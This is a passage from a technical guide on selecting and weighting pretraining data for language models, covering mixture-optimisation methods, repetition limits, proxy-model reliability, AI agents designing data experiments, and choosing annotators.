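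A computer can find the exact minimum of these formulas, but they are only estimates, and the mixture with the best prediction is likely to be one that the formula overrates. In fact, it did not produce the best large model. Chen and colleagues got better results by adding a penalty for moving away from the natural proportions *p*₀, which are the domains' shares of the available text:

penalty = *λ* × Σⱼ *p*ⱼ log(*p*ⱼ / *p*₀ⱼ)

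The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two mixtures. A *λ* of 0.05 worked best. With that value, raising code to 20% in a corpus of 95% web text and 5% code adds a penalty of about 0.007, so the change is worthwhile only if it improves the predicted average by more than 0.007 bits-per-byte.

### Limiting repetition

The best predicted mixture may need more text from a domain than exists, so the model would have to train on the same documents several times. Olmix limits this with a cap on each domain's share:

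*p*ⱼ ≤ *kN*ⱼ / *R*

where *N*ⱼ is the number of tokens available in domain *j*, *R* is the length of the whole training run in tokens, and *k* is the largest number of passes the developer will accept. Suppose a run has 6 trillion tokens and the developer has 0.3 trillion tokens of code. With four passes, code can fill at most 4 × 0.3 / 6, or 20%, of the mixture. A mixture with 40% code would need 2.4 trillion tokens of it, which means eight passes.

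It is best to apply the cap only when choosing the final mixture. When Chen and colleagues also applied it to the proxies' mixtures, the average score worsened from 0.765 to 0.786, probably because the proxies covered a narrower range of mixtures.

A cap on one domain changes the shares of others. As Chen and colleagues loosened the cap from two passes to no limit, the share of web pages about software development rose steadily and the share about literature fell. Literature had apparently been making up for a shortage of more useful text.

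The usual limit of four passes comes from Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that training on the same data for up to four passes works almost as well as training on new data. A model doesn't learn everything it can from a document in one pass, so the next few are still useful. But each pass leaves less to learn, and eventually the model starts memorising details that don't help it with other text.

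DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, a study by a data-curation company, describes this with a formula for the loss on unseen text from a specialised domain. In simplified form, after *T* tokens of training,

loss on unseen text = (*C* + *A* × *T*^(−*a*)) + *G* × *T*^*g*

The part in brackets is the model's loss on the specialised text it trains on, which keeps falling. *G* × *T*^*g* is the gap between that loss and the loss on similar text the model has not seen, and it keeps growing. Repetition helps at first because the training loss falls faster than the gap grows. Later the gap grows faster, and repetition does harm.

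DatologyAI trained a 1-billion-parameter model on web text mixed with about 300 million tokens of written music. When music made up 10% of the mixture, the loss on unseen music began to rise after 50 to 70 billion tokens of training, or roughly 17 to 23 passes over the music. At 5%, the music was still useful after 200 billion tokens, or about 33 passes.

This result is compatible with the limit of four, because Muennighoff and colleagues asked when repeated text stops being nearly as good as new text. A tenth pass can be much less useful than new text but still help a developer who has no more music to add. The surrounding text also seems to make extra passes more useful. When DatologyAI trained on the specialised text alone, the loss on unseen text began to rise after about five passes.

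Olmo 3's final pretraining mixture shows how unevenly a developer may repeat its sources:

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mixture | Share | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Maths web pages | 34 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% | 4.5 |
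| arXiv papers | 21 billion | 51 billion | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.04% | 0.7 |

Individual web pages vary a lot around the average. Within each topic, the team dropped the lowest-rated pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. In a separate experiment, they selected 250 billion tokens from a pool of 1 trillion. Repeating the top 5% of pages and filling the rest with single copies of other pages gave better results than using the top quarter once. Apparently, a fifth copy of an excellent page can be more useful than a mediocre page the model has never seen.

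### Adding a source that arrives late

Developers rarely get all their sources at once. If the court rulings arrive after the developer has set the shares of 24 web topics, starting again with all 25 domains would take 3 × (25 + 1) = 78 proxy runs. Olmix describes a method called mixture reuse that needs fewer runs. The developer freezes the proportions among the 24 topics and treats them as one domain. That leaves two domains, the old mixture and the court rulings, so 3 × (2 + 1) = 9 runs are enough.

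To get the final mixture, the developer multiplies each domain's old share by the old mixture's share of the new one. Suppose three domains had shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, and the new runs give 40% to the old mixture and 60% to the new source. The final shares are 10%, 10% and 20% for the three domains and 60% for the new source.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a series of five changes like those in the development of Olmo 3. They began with the 24 web topics, added code in 15 programming languages, then added six more sources. After that they reformatted one of the six, a set of academic PDFs, removed another and split the PDFs by topic, which left 64 domains. They compared the final mixtures by training models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens:

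| Method | Proxy runs | Improvement in bits-per-byte over natural proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting again after each change | 832 | 12.2% |
| Starting again, with about a third of the runs | similar to reuse | 10.8% |
| Mixture reuse | 216 | 11.6% |
| Mixture reuse, recomputing some old shares | 272 | 12.0% |

Mixture reuse kept 95% of the benefit with 74% fewer runs. Training on the best mixture took about a third as many steps to reach the final score achieved with the natural proportions.

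The compute saved is small for a developer with a large budget. Each proxy has 30 million parameters and trains on 3 billion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, all 832 runs take about 4.5 × 10²⁰ operations. Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took roughly 2.5 × 10²³ operations, so even starting again every time would add only about 0.2%. Nine runs are still much quicker to organise than 78, and larger proxies would increase the compute saved.

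Reuse works badly when the new source changes the best proportions among the old domains. Under the assumption that the log-linear formula holds, Chen and colleagues prove that

loss from reuse ≤ *C* × *κ* × ‖frozen proportions − best proportions‖

where *C* is a constant and the last term is the distance between the proportions the developer froze and the ones that would now be best. The coupling *κ* is large when the old and new domains affect the same tests. The frozen proportions also tend to be further from the best ones when the new source takes a large share of the mixture.

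Adding code to the web topics caused this problem. Most topics kept roughly the right proportions, but the best share for web pages about software development changed a lot, because those pages and the new code both affect the coding tests. Recomputing that topic's share together with the share of new code removed much of the loss. For a single new source, this would mean three domains, and 12 runs instead of nine. For court rulings, the obvious topic to recompute would be the one that contains legal pages. Chen and colleagues have no automatic way to find such overlaps, so the developer has to guess.

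### The tests decide the mixture

When the Olmo 3 team used this procedure on web text, the new mixture had far more science, maths, technology and software development. In models with 1 billion parameters, it lowered average bits-per-byte by 0.056 compared with the natural proportions. The largest gain on a single task was 0.209, but 13 of the 54 tasks got worse, by up to 0.035. The team set these shares on an existing web corpus while its own was still unfinished, and assumed that they would suit the new one.

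The resulting mixture depends on which tests go into the average. When the team optimised for question answering, maths or coding alone, it got a different mixture each time, one that favoured the targeted capability. The mixture also depends on how the tests are counted. The Olmix experiments counted each subset of MMLU, and each programming-language version of a coding test, as a separate task, so a capability with many small tests had more influence than one with a single large test.

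For the legal assistant, a mixture chosen with the Olmix tests could easily give court rulings too little, since those tests concentrate on maths, code and common sense. The developer can correct this fairly cheaply. It can run a new legal test on the proxies it has already trained, fit one more formula, and give that test more weight in the average:

minimise Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *f*ᵢ(*p*), where the weights *w*ᵢ sum to one

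This requires new training only if none of the proxies were trained on court rulings. The developer can also limit how much performance on any other task may drop, but still has to choose the weights.

### When to add specialised data

Developers also have to decide which stage of training a source's share applies to. The Olmo 3 team saved small, valuable sources for midtraining because it expected them to make little difference among the trillions of other tokens in pretraining. It also kept question-and-answer data out of pretraining, partly because such data raises test scores so much that other sources are hard to judge.

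DatologyAI argues for adding specialised data much earlier. Besides music, it tested chemistry and mathematical proofs, with about 300 million tokens of each. It trained some models on 200 billion tokens of general text and mixed up to 5% specialised text into the training data of others from the start. It then fine-tuned every model on the specialised text until the loss on unseen examples stopped falling.

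The models that had seen the specialised text early did better in all three fields, with a final loss 2.0% lower for music, 1.5% lower for proofs and 0.8% lower for chemistry. These differences are small, but the models needed 1.4 to 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens to match the other models' results. With 2% specialised text, accuracy rose by up to 6 points on a multiple-choice version of MATH. These models also lost less of their general ability during fine-tuning, probably because they had less left to learn. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data reduced the gap between the two groups but did not close it.

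The best share of music fell as training got longer. With under 30 billion tokens, 10% music gave the lowest loss. By 200 billion tokens the best share was between 2% and 5%, and after about 280 billion, 2% did better than 5%. A developer who copied these percentages into a run the size of Olmo 3's would repeat the data far too often. Even 1% of that run's 5.9 trillion tokens is 59 billion, or almost 200 passes over a dataset of 300 million tokens. To keep to 33 passes, the share would have to be about 0.17%.

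Smaller datasets did better when they were added late in training. With 30 million tokens of music, the best option was to add 1% music during the last 20 billion tokens. DatologyAI attributes the poor results of adding the music early to too much repetition. But it also tried a 0.1% share over the full 200 billion tokens, which gives the same number of passes, about seven, so timing itself may also matter when the dataset is very small. With only 3 million tokens, even the late addition meant about 67 passes, and the model overfitted badly.

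This study mainly compares early exposure with fine-tuning alone, so it is good evidence against saving all the new data for the end but weaker evidence against midtraining. It also measures success in one narrow field at a time, whereas a developer of a general-purpose model would rarely fine-tune on court rulings alone.

The repetition cap is a more practical reason to prefer midtraining for a moderately sized source. If the developer has 15 billion tokens of rulings, four passes would supply only 1% of a 6-trillion-token run. In a midtraining run of 100 billion tokens, a 10% share would use 10 billion tokens, with no repetition.

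### Choosing more informative mixtures

Most methods draw the proxies' mixtures at random around the natural proportions. When a corpus has hundreds of domains, these mixtures are so similar that they reveal little about any one domain. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) uses more extreme mixtures. For one proxy, it puts the domains in a random order and adds each one up to its cap until the mixture is full, so nearly every domain is either at its cap or absent. The next proxy uses the same order in reverse, so it trains mostly on what the previous one left out.

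With these mixtures, a plain linear formula was enough. It gives each domain a single score, and the developer fills the final mixture with the highest-scoring domains, again up to their caps. Baniecki and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters to compare the methods, using caps that allowed no repetition. The table gives accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, and on HellaSwag:

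| Domains and test | Natural proportions | RegMix | Olmix | LinMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 domains, ARC | 43.7 | 49.6 | 48.6 | 51.0 |
| 288 domains, ARC | 43.6 | 44.9 | 43.5 | 51.1 |
| 24 domains, HellaSwag | 54.3 | 56.3 | 55.0 | 56.8 |
| 288 domains, HellaSwag | 54.1 | 54.7 | 55.0 | 61.5 |

LinMix's lead grows from slight with 24 domains to large with 288. Dividing the corpus more finely improved its results on HellaSwag and made no difference on ARC. In a larger experiment with 40 domains and 4-billion-parameter models, the model trained on LinMix's mixture solved 44.4% of the Python problems in MBPP, compared with 30.4% for RegMix and 30.2% for Olmix.

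Each figure comes from one training run, so the small gaps could be noise. It is also unclear whether LinMix uses less compute. Baniecki and colleagues trained 512 proxies for 24 domains, where Olmix recommends 75, and 1,024 for 288 domains, where the same rule gives 867. Optimising for a single test also produced some odd choices. For HellaSwag with 24 topics, the linear formula filled the mixture with health, hobbies, food and adult content. Changing the formula to allow for diminishing returns added four more topics and improved the result.

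Mao and Du also found that extreme mixtures are more informative. Most of the mixtures they chose contain a single domain or equal parts of two. In a simulation, a formula fitted to runs on such mixtures ranked other mixtures as well as it did when fitted to RegMix's original 512 runs, with about a quarter fewer runs. But they used the same formula to generate the simulated results, which makes the task easier than it would be with real models.

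### Searching by merging models

A developer can also avoid training a separate proxy for every mixture. DeMix, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, introduce, trains one model for each source and then averages the models' parameters. All the models start from the same base model, and each trains on a half-and-half mixture of its own source and general text. To imitate a mixture with 70% of one source and 30% of another, the program calculates

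merged model = 0.7 × model 1 + 0.3 × model 2

Averaging takes almost no computation, so the developer can test hundreds of mixtures and then fit a regression as usual. It is only an approximation, and it works only if training changes the parameters fairly little (about 10% in these experiments). The merged models also became clearly worse at predicting how real mixtures would rank when general text made up a quarter of each model's data instead of half.

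To check the method, Li and colleagues trained 96 models on real mixtures of seven datasets and compared their ranking with that of the merged models. The correlation was 0.81, and the merging method used about 211 billion training tokens in total. Ordinary proxies needed 1,344 billion tokens to reach 0.82 and reached only 0.53 with 224 billion.

DeMix's advantage was smaller with 15 datasets because it needs a model for each one. It used 451 billion tokens and reached a correlation of 0.83, while ordinary proxies used 448 billion and reached 0.81. DeMix was still better at ranking the top quarter of mixtures, the ones a developer would choose between, with a correlation of 0.59 against 0.41.

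DeMix suits a source that arrives late, since the developer only has to train one more model, on about 30 billion tokens in this setup. It takes less computation than other methods that use large proxies, but its models have 1.7 billion parameters, so the seven-dataset search still takes about 50 times as much computation as 78 Olmix runs. The extra computation is easier to justify if the developer is targeting maths or code, where Li and colleagues argue that very small proxies are unreliable.

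## When small experiments give the wrong answer

Every method so far assumes that data that helps a small or short training run will also help the full one. The developer of the legal assistant cannot afford to check this, but researchers can check it at modest model sizes by training the larger models on every candidate dataset, including those a developer would have rejected. They have found that small experiments work much better than guessing but fail in a few predictable ways, some of which take almost no extra work to fix.

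### How often small models pick the better corpus

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora. Some corpora were well-known web collections, such as C4 and DCLM-Baseline, and others were variants with a different filter, or without code or Reddit. They trained each combination of size and corpus with three random seeds. A seed fixes the model's starting parameters and the order of its data, so runs that differ only in their seeds show how much luck affects a score. Training all 1,050 models took about 820,000 processor-hours, which would cost $1.6 million at $2 an hour.

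The 25 corpora make 300 pairs. For each pair, Magnusson and colleagues checked whether the small models favoured the same corpus as the 1-billion-parameter models, whose scores they averaged over the three seeds:

decision accuracy = pairs in the same order at both sizes / all pairs

The average scores of 150-million-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks ranked about 80% of the pairs of corpora correctly, or about 240 of 300. Guessing would get 150 right. Each of these models needs about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter model, so a developer could test all 25 corpora with about half the compute of one larger run.

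A smaller experiment with fine-tuning data gave a similar result. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports scores for seven selections of data at two model sizes, 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. In 17 of the 21 pairs, or 81%, the same selection scored higher at both sizes. Decision accuracy counts the other four pairs as equal mistakes, but some matter more than others. In one, the selections scored 51.92 and 51.90 on the larger model, so choosing the wrong one would have made almost no difference. In another, the selection that ranked third on the small model fell to fifth on the larger one, 2.5 points behind a selection it had beaten.

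The 80% figure also depends heavily on the benchmark. On the easy ARC science questions, Magnusson and colleagues could predict the order of the corpora with 100,000 times less compute than the large runs used. Predicting the order on HellaSwag took far more compute. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, they could predict the order better than chance only with partly trained copies of the 1-billion-parameter models.

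The DataDecide result also covers only a fairly small increase in compute. Its largest models used about 50 times the compute of its 150-million-parameter models. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 used roughly 18,000 times the compute of those same small models, and nobody has measured decision accuracy across a gap that large.

### Why fitting curves did not help, and when it should

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of a method that trains models of several sizes on each corpus, fits a curve to the results, and extends the curve to the size of the final model. None gave better decisions than using the same compute to rank the corpora at one model size. Their standard version's predictions of the 1-billion-parameter models' accuracy were off by 3.1 points on average. Errors of that size can easily reverse the order of two corpora that are 2 points apart, unless both predictions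 are off in the same direction.

Other researchers argue that curves are necessary. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* points out that a test at one size cannot show whether an advantage will last, grow or reverse. The team trained 53 models on each dataset to find out. Ostapenko and colleagues saw a reversal in their medical experiment, where filtered web text overtook rephrased text as the budget grew.

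The two positions are compatible. Apart from noise, a ranking from small models fails only when one corpus overtakes another between the small model size and the large one. In DataDecide, at most about a fifth of the pairs could have switched order this way. Most of its corpora were web text with different filters, so it is not surprising that their curves stayed roughly parallel. Ostapenko and colleagues, by contrast, compared very different kinds of sources.

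A developer choosing between two filters should therefore probably do one run per filter, at the largest size the budget allows. Testing at several sizes makes more sense for comparing a small set of excellent documents with a large set of ordinary ones, or for choosing a setting whose best value is known to change with scale, such as how strictly to filter. Better ways of fitting curves could also change the DataDecide result. A curve fitted across sizes can predict that two options will swap ranks at a larger size, which a ranking at one size cannot do even with many seeds.

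### Benchmarks that cannot separate the candidates

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, explain much of the difference between benchmarks with two quantities. Signal is how far apart a benchmark places a group of models trained on different data:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

Noise is how much one model's score jumps around near the end of training. Developers save copies of a model, known as checkpoints, as training proceeds, and the last few should be almost equally good:

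noise = standard deviation of the last checkpoints' scores / their average

Suppose 25 models score between 30 and 36 on one benchmark and between 30 and 31 on another, and each model's score varies by 0.5 points across its last checkpoints on both. The signal-to-noise ratio is about 12 on the first benchmark and 2 on the second. A developer could rank most of the models with the first benchmark and very few with the second.

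The ratio of signal to noise predicted decision accuracy, though neither did by itself. Across benchmarks, the ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in decision accuracy when models of 60 to 750 million parameters were used to predict the ranking at 1 billion. It also takes little compute to measure. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models that differed only in their starting parameters or data order, and found that the noise between these runs correlated closely with the noise between the last checkpoints of a single run. A developer who has saved those checkpoints can therefore estimate the noise without any more training.

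A benchmark with a poor ratio may improve with a different score. Instead of checking whether the model solves a problem, the developer can measure bits-per-byte on a correct solution written by a person. Heineman and colleagues report how this changed decision accuracy between models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits-per-byte |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 46% | 77% |
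| Minerva MATH (competition maths) | 51% | 90% |
| MBPP (Python problems) | 68% | 93% |

These gains are less impressive than they look, because decision accuracy is calculated here using the same measure for the small and large models. The gains show that small models can predict which corpus will make a larger model better at predicting solutions, which is different from making it better at solving problems.

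In a harder test, Magnusson and colleagues gave the small models a continuous score, the probability of the correct answer, but still judged the large ones by accuracy. Decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80% on two sets of programming problems. It stayed near chance on GSM8K and Minerva MATH, and passed 80% there only when they judged the large models by probability too. The large models, with 1 billion parameters, solve few such maths problems, so their ranking by accuracy may be mostly noise. Either way, a developer buying maths data has less reason to trust a very small model than the table suggests.

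Continuous scores also lose their advantage as the small model approaches the size of the large one. Plain accuracy tended to become the better guide once the small model's compute was within a factor of ten of the large model's.

Developers can also drop the noisiest parts of a benchmark. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and Heineman and colleagues got a better signal-to-noise ratio from the best 16 than from all 57. Using a subset is reasonable for comparing general corpora, but the legal assistant's developer should check that it still includes MMLU's law subjects.

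### How the learning rate can reverse a ranking

Data teams usually train every proxy model with the same settings. Wang and colleagues, in their study of proxy models, argue that this is unfair because the team that trains the final model will adjust its settings to suit the corpus it receives. The relevant measure is therefore how well each corpus performs with settings tuned to it. Comparing corpora with one fixed set may instead favor whichever corpus happens to suit those settings.

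One example compares two versions of DCLM-Baseline, one of which was filtered more strictly for repetitive text, by training a 125-million-parameter model on each. At one ordinary learning rate, the original version did better on both validation loss and benchmarks, but at a slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better on both.

A single training step shows how this can happen. If *η* is the learning rate, the step changes the loss on the validation text by approximately

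change in loss ≈ −*ηa* + *η*²*b*/2

The alignment *a* measures how closely the direction in which the corpus pushes the model matches the direction that would lower the validation loss. The curvature *b* measures how sharply the validation loss bends upwards along the step, and so how much too large a step harms the model. Mathematically, *a* is the dot product of the two gradients, and *b* comes from the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss.

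Here are two invented corpora. Corpus A has the better alignment but also the greater curvature.

| Learning rate | Corpus A (*a* = 10, *b* = 20) | Corpus B (*a* = 9, *b* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.90 | −0.85 |
| 0.4 | −2.40 | −2.80 |

Corpus A lowers the loss more at the small learning rate, and corpus B does so at the large one. The order flips where the two changes are equal, at

*η* = 2(*a*_A − *a*_B) / (*b*_A − *b*_B)

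which is 0.2 in this case. The closer two corpora are in alignment, the lower this point is, so similar candidates are the easiest to put in the wrong order.

The formula explains why a ranking can flip, but not which ranking to trust. To find out, Wang and colleagues built 23 data recipes: ten mixtures of domains from the Pile (a public corpus), three well-known web corpora, six blends of higher- and lower-rated pages, and four versions of DCLM-Baseline with different rules for removing repetitive text. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on each recipe and searched for the best learning rate, batch size (the number of examples per step) and weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small) for each one. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

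With ordinary learning rates, the small proxies' rankings of the recipes matched the tuned models' rankings only moderately well, at a rank correlation below 0.75. When the proxies used learning rates below 10⁻⁴, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three families of proxy. If the recipes' scores follow a bell curve, decision accuracy rose from roughly under 78% to over 88%.

The remedy is therefore to train proxies with a tiny learning rate. Wang and colleagues recommend a rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, which for language models generally means between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. The paper is inconsistent about which rate produced its headline result, a correlation above 0.95. It is 10⁻⁵ in the introduction and 10⁻⁶ in the caption of the matching chart, but both are within the recommended range. Around 10⁻⁷, the computer starts to round the updates away.

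Using tiny learning rates costs nothing extra and may save money. Rankings varied less between seeds at these rates, and in one test with a 70-million-parameter proxy they were already reliable after 27% of the training steps.

A tiny learning rate also makes the choice of validation text more important, because the ranking then mostly reflects how closely each corpus resembles that text. If the validation set contains no law, court rulings will rank low no matter how much they would improve legal answers. A model that has barely learned anything is also unlikely to show which corpus is better for writing programs, and Wang and colleagues tested only loss and five multiple-choice benchmarks. Their proof that the ranking is correct covers a much simpler kind of model than a language model. They also trained from scratch with no repeated data, so nobody yet knows whether a tiny learning rate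 would improve a microanneal, which starts from a capable model.

These experiments also suggest some caution about DataDecide. Its 150-million-parameter models got 80% of the pairs right, even though their learning rate of 4.2 × 10⁻³ was 14 times the ordinary rate in Wang and colleagues' experiments with a model of similar size. But Magnusson and colleagues used one formula to set the learning rate at every size, including the largest, and never tuned it to a corpus. The 80% therefore measures how well small models predict large ones trained in the same fixed way, and the figure could be lower for tuned models.

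### Short runs repeat scarce data too little

Suppose a developer has 120 million tokens of excellent text and plans a training run of 4.8 billion tokens. If that text makes up 10% of the mixture, the run needs 480 million tokens of it, so the model trains on all of it four times. To test the mixture with less compute, the developer trains on one-sixteenth as many tokens, 300 million. The 10% share is now 30 million tokens, so the model trains on only a quarter of the text, once.

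The short run tests fresh text, while the full run will use text that the model has already seen three times. It will therefore tend to overrate the source. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, correct for this by shrinking the source along with the run. If the developer keeps one-sixteenth of the excellent text, or 7.5 million tokens, a 10% share of the short run again means four passes:

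(300 million × 0.1) / 7.5 million = 4

A run of *T* tokens that draws a share *h* of them from a source of *n* tokens makes *Th*/*n* passes over that source, so dividing both *T* and *n* by 16 leaves the number of passes unchanged.

Zhou and colleagues tested the correction by mixing FineWeb, a large web corpus, with 117 million tokens of WikiText, a set of high-quality Wikipedia articles. The full run used about 3.7 billion tokens. They varied WikiText's share of the mixture in steps of 5 percentage points and looked for the share that gave the lowest loss on unseen WikiText. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best share was 15%, which meant nearly five passes over the articles.

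A run one-sixteenth as long, with no correction, got the share of web text wrong by 0.85. The right share was 0.85, so the short run must have recommended no web text. This makes sense because a run that short could train on WikiText alone and make only two passes over it. The full run would have made 32 passes with the same mixture. Cutting WikiText in the same proportion as the run reduced the error to 0.10. With medical abstracts from PubMed, the same correction reduced the error from 0.70 to 0.15.

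The correction is much less impressive against a developer who tests more than one run length. Zhou and colleagues also drew a straight line through the best number of passes at each length and extended it to the full run. The table shows the errors for WikiText with the 1.17-billion-parameter model:

| Run lengths tested | Tokens per mixture, as a share of the full run | Error without correction | Error with correction |
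|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 6% | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 1/16 and 1/8 | 19% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1/16, 1/8 and 1/4 | 44% | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 | 94% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

With two lengths, the uncorrected method does about as well, and with three or four it does better. The correction therefore helps because it needs only one short run per mixture, while the uncorrected method needs two and about three times as many tokens. Both methods require training on every mixture tried, so ten mixtures at the shortest length would still use about 60% of the tokens in a full run.

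Zhou and colleagues first used experiments at one short length to find the best mixture of three data sources for a 757-million-parameter model. They estimated that web text should make up 85% of the mixture, but the best share was 65%. Adding experiments at a second length corrected the estimate.

The method also failed for the smallest model (30 million parameters), with an error of 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the uncorrected run. That model did best with about 24 passes over WikiText, and matching that many passes in a short run left very little distinct text to learn from.

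Most of these configurations were run only once, and success was measured by loss on the scarce text itself, which favours using more of it. The 15% share therefore doesn't show how much Wikipedia a general-purpose model needs. But the arithmetic of repetition applies to any scarce source, and a developer can check it before training anything. A cap like the one in Olmix doesn't replace this check, because the small models used to choose the mixture may never have trained on the same text from that source twice.

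### The best mixture changes with model size

Zhou and colleagues kept the model the same size and changed only the length of training. Across the sizes they tested, however, the best share of WikiText in the full run fell from about 75% at 30 million parameters to 35% at 124 million and 15% at both 757 million and 1.17 billion. A developer who used the smallest model to choose a mixture for the largest would have used about five times the best share of WikiText. One likely reason is that larger models start to memorise repeated text sooner.

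Size also matters when repetition is not the issue. The experiments with benchmark-targeted filtering had already found that larger models prefer lighter filtering. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, studied mixtures of English, Chinese, code, maths and knowledge-rich text. They treat a model's parameters as a limited capacity that training divides among different kinds of content, and from this they derive a formula for the validation loss:

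loss = *C* + Σᵢ *K*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ^*α*ᵢ × *M*^*β*ᵢ)

Here *M* is the size of the model, *s*ᵢ is the share of content type *i* in the mixture, and the other letters are constants that the developer fits to small runs. The best mixture changes with *M* unless *β* is the same for every content type, in which case a larger *M* shrinks all the terms equally.

In their training runs, going from a small model to a large one reduced the loss on knowledge-rich text 4.3 times as much as going from small to medium. For maths, the ratio was only 2.4, so the gains from size were levelling off earlier. The mixtures they calculated for larger models therefore had a larger share of knowledge-rich text and smaller shares of maths and code.

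To test the formula, they fitted it to models with up to 7 billion parameters and used it to choose a data mixture for one with 55 billion. These are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, at most 150 million in the small models and 1.2 billion in the large one. With the calculated mixture, the large model had a weighted average score of 0.532 on seven benchmarks. It scored 0.514 with the mixture from DoReMi, which doesn't adjust for model size, and 0.519 and 0.526 with those from two earlier formulas.

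The same comparison also shows that a mixture from a small model can be useful. Human-designed recipes had the lowest score, 0.496, even though Li and colleagues had tried many of them on the large model itself and kept the best. Copying the small model's mixture scored higher, and adjusting for size added another 1.8 points. Size may not explain all of that gain, since DoReMi also chooses its mixture by a different criterion.

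Li and colleagues advise developers who can train models at several sizes to put most of a fixed budget into the smallest and largest sizes and less into those in between. This split gave them the best predictions about large models.

### Letting AI agents choose the experiments

AI agents can now design many of these experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave agents eight research tasks, including selecting pretraining data. The agent being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same second agent always wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one processor. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same rules, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept the best human attempt for comparison.

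The best expert needed 2.3 times as much processor time as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. At that price, a developer could afford controls that teams often skip, such as a second seed, a lower learning rate or a matched number of passes.

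However, the agents did not reliably use such controls. The strongest human attempts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

Picking the data source with the best score is risky when many are tested, because the best of many noisy results is usually a lucky one. Suppose all the sources are equally good, and luck typically moves each score by about 1 point. The best of ten will look about 1.5 points better than it is, and the best of a hundred about 2.5 points better. An agent that tests a hundred sources once each will almost always find an apparent winner, even when none is better than the rest.

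TasteVal also leaves out the hardest part of choosing data, which is guessing how a small model's score will translate to a large one. Its agents could check their work against validation examples of the same kind as the final test. Jaffe and Sherburn came closer to the real situation when they withheld the validation examples and the scoring method on four tasks. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts, unlike the agents, had scores available as they worked. Without the validation examples, Opus 4.5 mostly built its own tests out of its training data, and these often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 more often looked for public datasets that resembled what it expected the real test to contain.

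Agents are getting better at predicting the results of experiments, which could save the cost of running them. On 1,173 experiments from the TasteVal attempts, the best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of a naive guess (that the next score will equal the last one) and the limit set by random variation. *rTaste* (2026) describes a related test in which agents read a recent paper, proposed five inexpensive experiments and predicted the results. The agents were weaker at judging their own proposals, and a team of agents did not propose measurably better experiments than a single agent. *rTaste* also cites a risk assessment by the evaluator METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or budgets.

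For now, it seems sensible to let agents run the comparisons but to decide in advance how many seeds and which validation text to use, and how large a gap counts as real.

### Warning signs

A developer should repeat a small experiment, or pay for a larger one, if any of these is true:

- The gap between two sources is no bigger than the gap between two runs that differ only in their seeds.
- The order of the sources changes when the learning rate is 10 times lower.
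- The final run will make more passes over a scarce source than the test did.
- A source's lead shrinks as the runs get longer or the models get bigger.
- The small models score close to chance on the benchmark that decides the matter.
- The validation text contains little of what the new source is supposed to teach.
- The winner came from a long list of candidates, each tested once.

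## Choosing the people who write and label data

Court rulings contain very little that resembles a good answer to a tenant who has just received an eviction notice. To teach the legal assistant to write such answers, the developer needs people to write examples, or to compare and grade answers from a model. As with other data sources, groups of annotators differ in price, knowledge and habitual mistakes, and the developer can test a small batch of a group's work before buying more.

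### Who the annotators are

Developers mostly choose from five groups. Crowd workers do small tasks through websites such as Prolific and Toloka. Contractors work for a data vendor, usually on one project at a time and with more detailed instructions. Domain experts, such as lawyers and doctors, often work through the same vendors at much higher rates. A developer can also have its own staff do the work, or collect votes from people who use its product.

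| Group | What they know | Whose views they bring | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | General knowledge | People with time for online piecework | Missing faults that need special knowledge to spot |
| Contractors | The project's rules | Whoever the vendor could recruit | Rushing, or all following the same bad instruction |
| Domain experts | One field in depth | A few members of one profession | Putting one person's opinion into much of the data |
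| Staff | What the model is for | People who build AI | Trusting a model's output too readily |
| Product users | Their own needs | Whoever chooses to vote | Judging style instead of accuracy |

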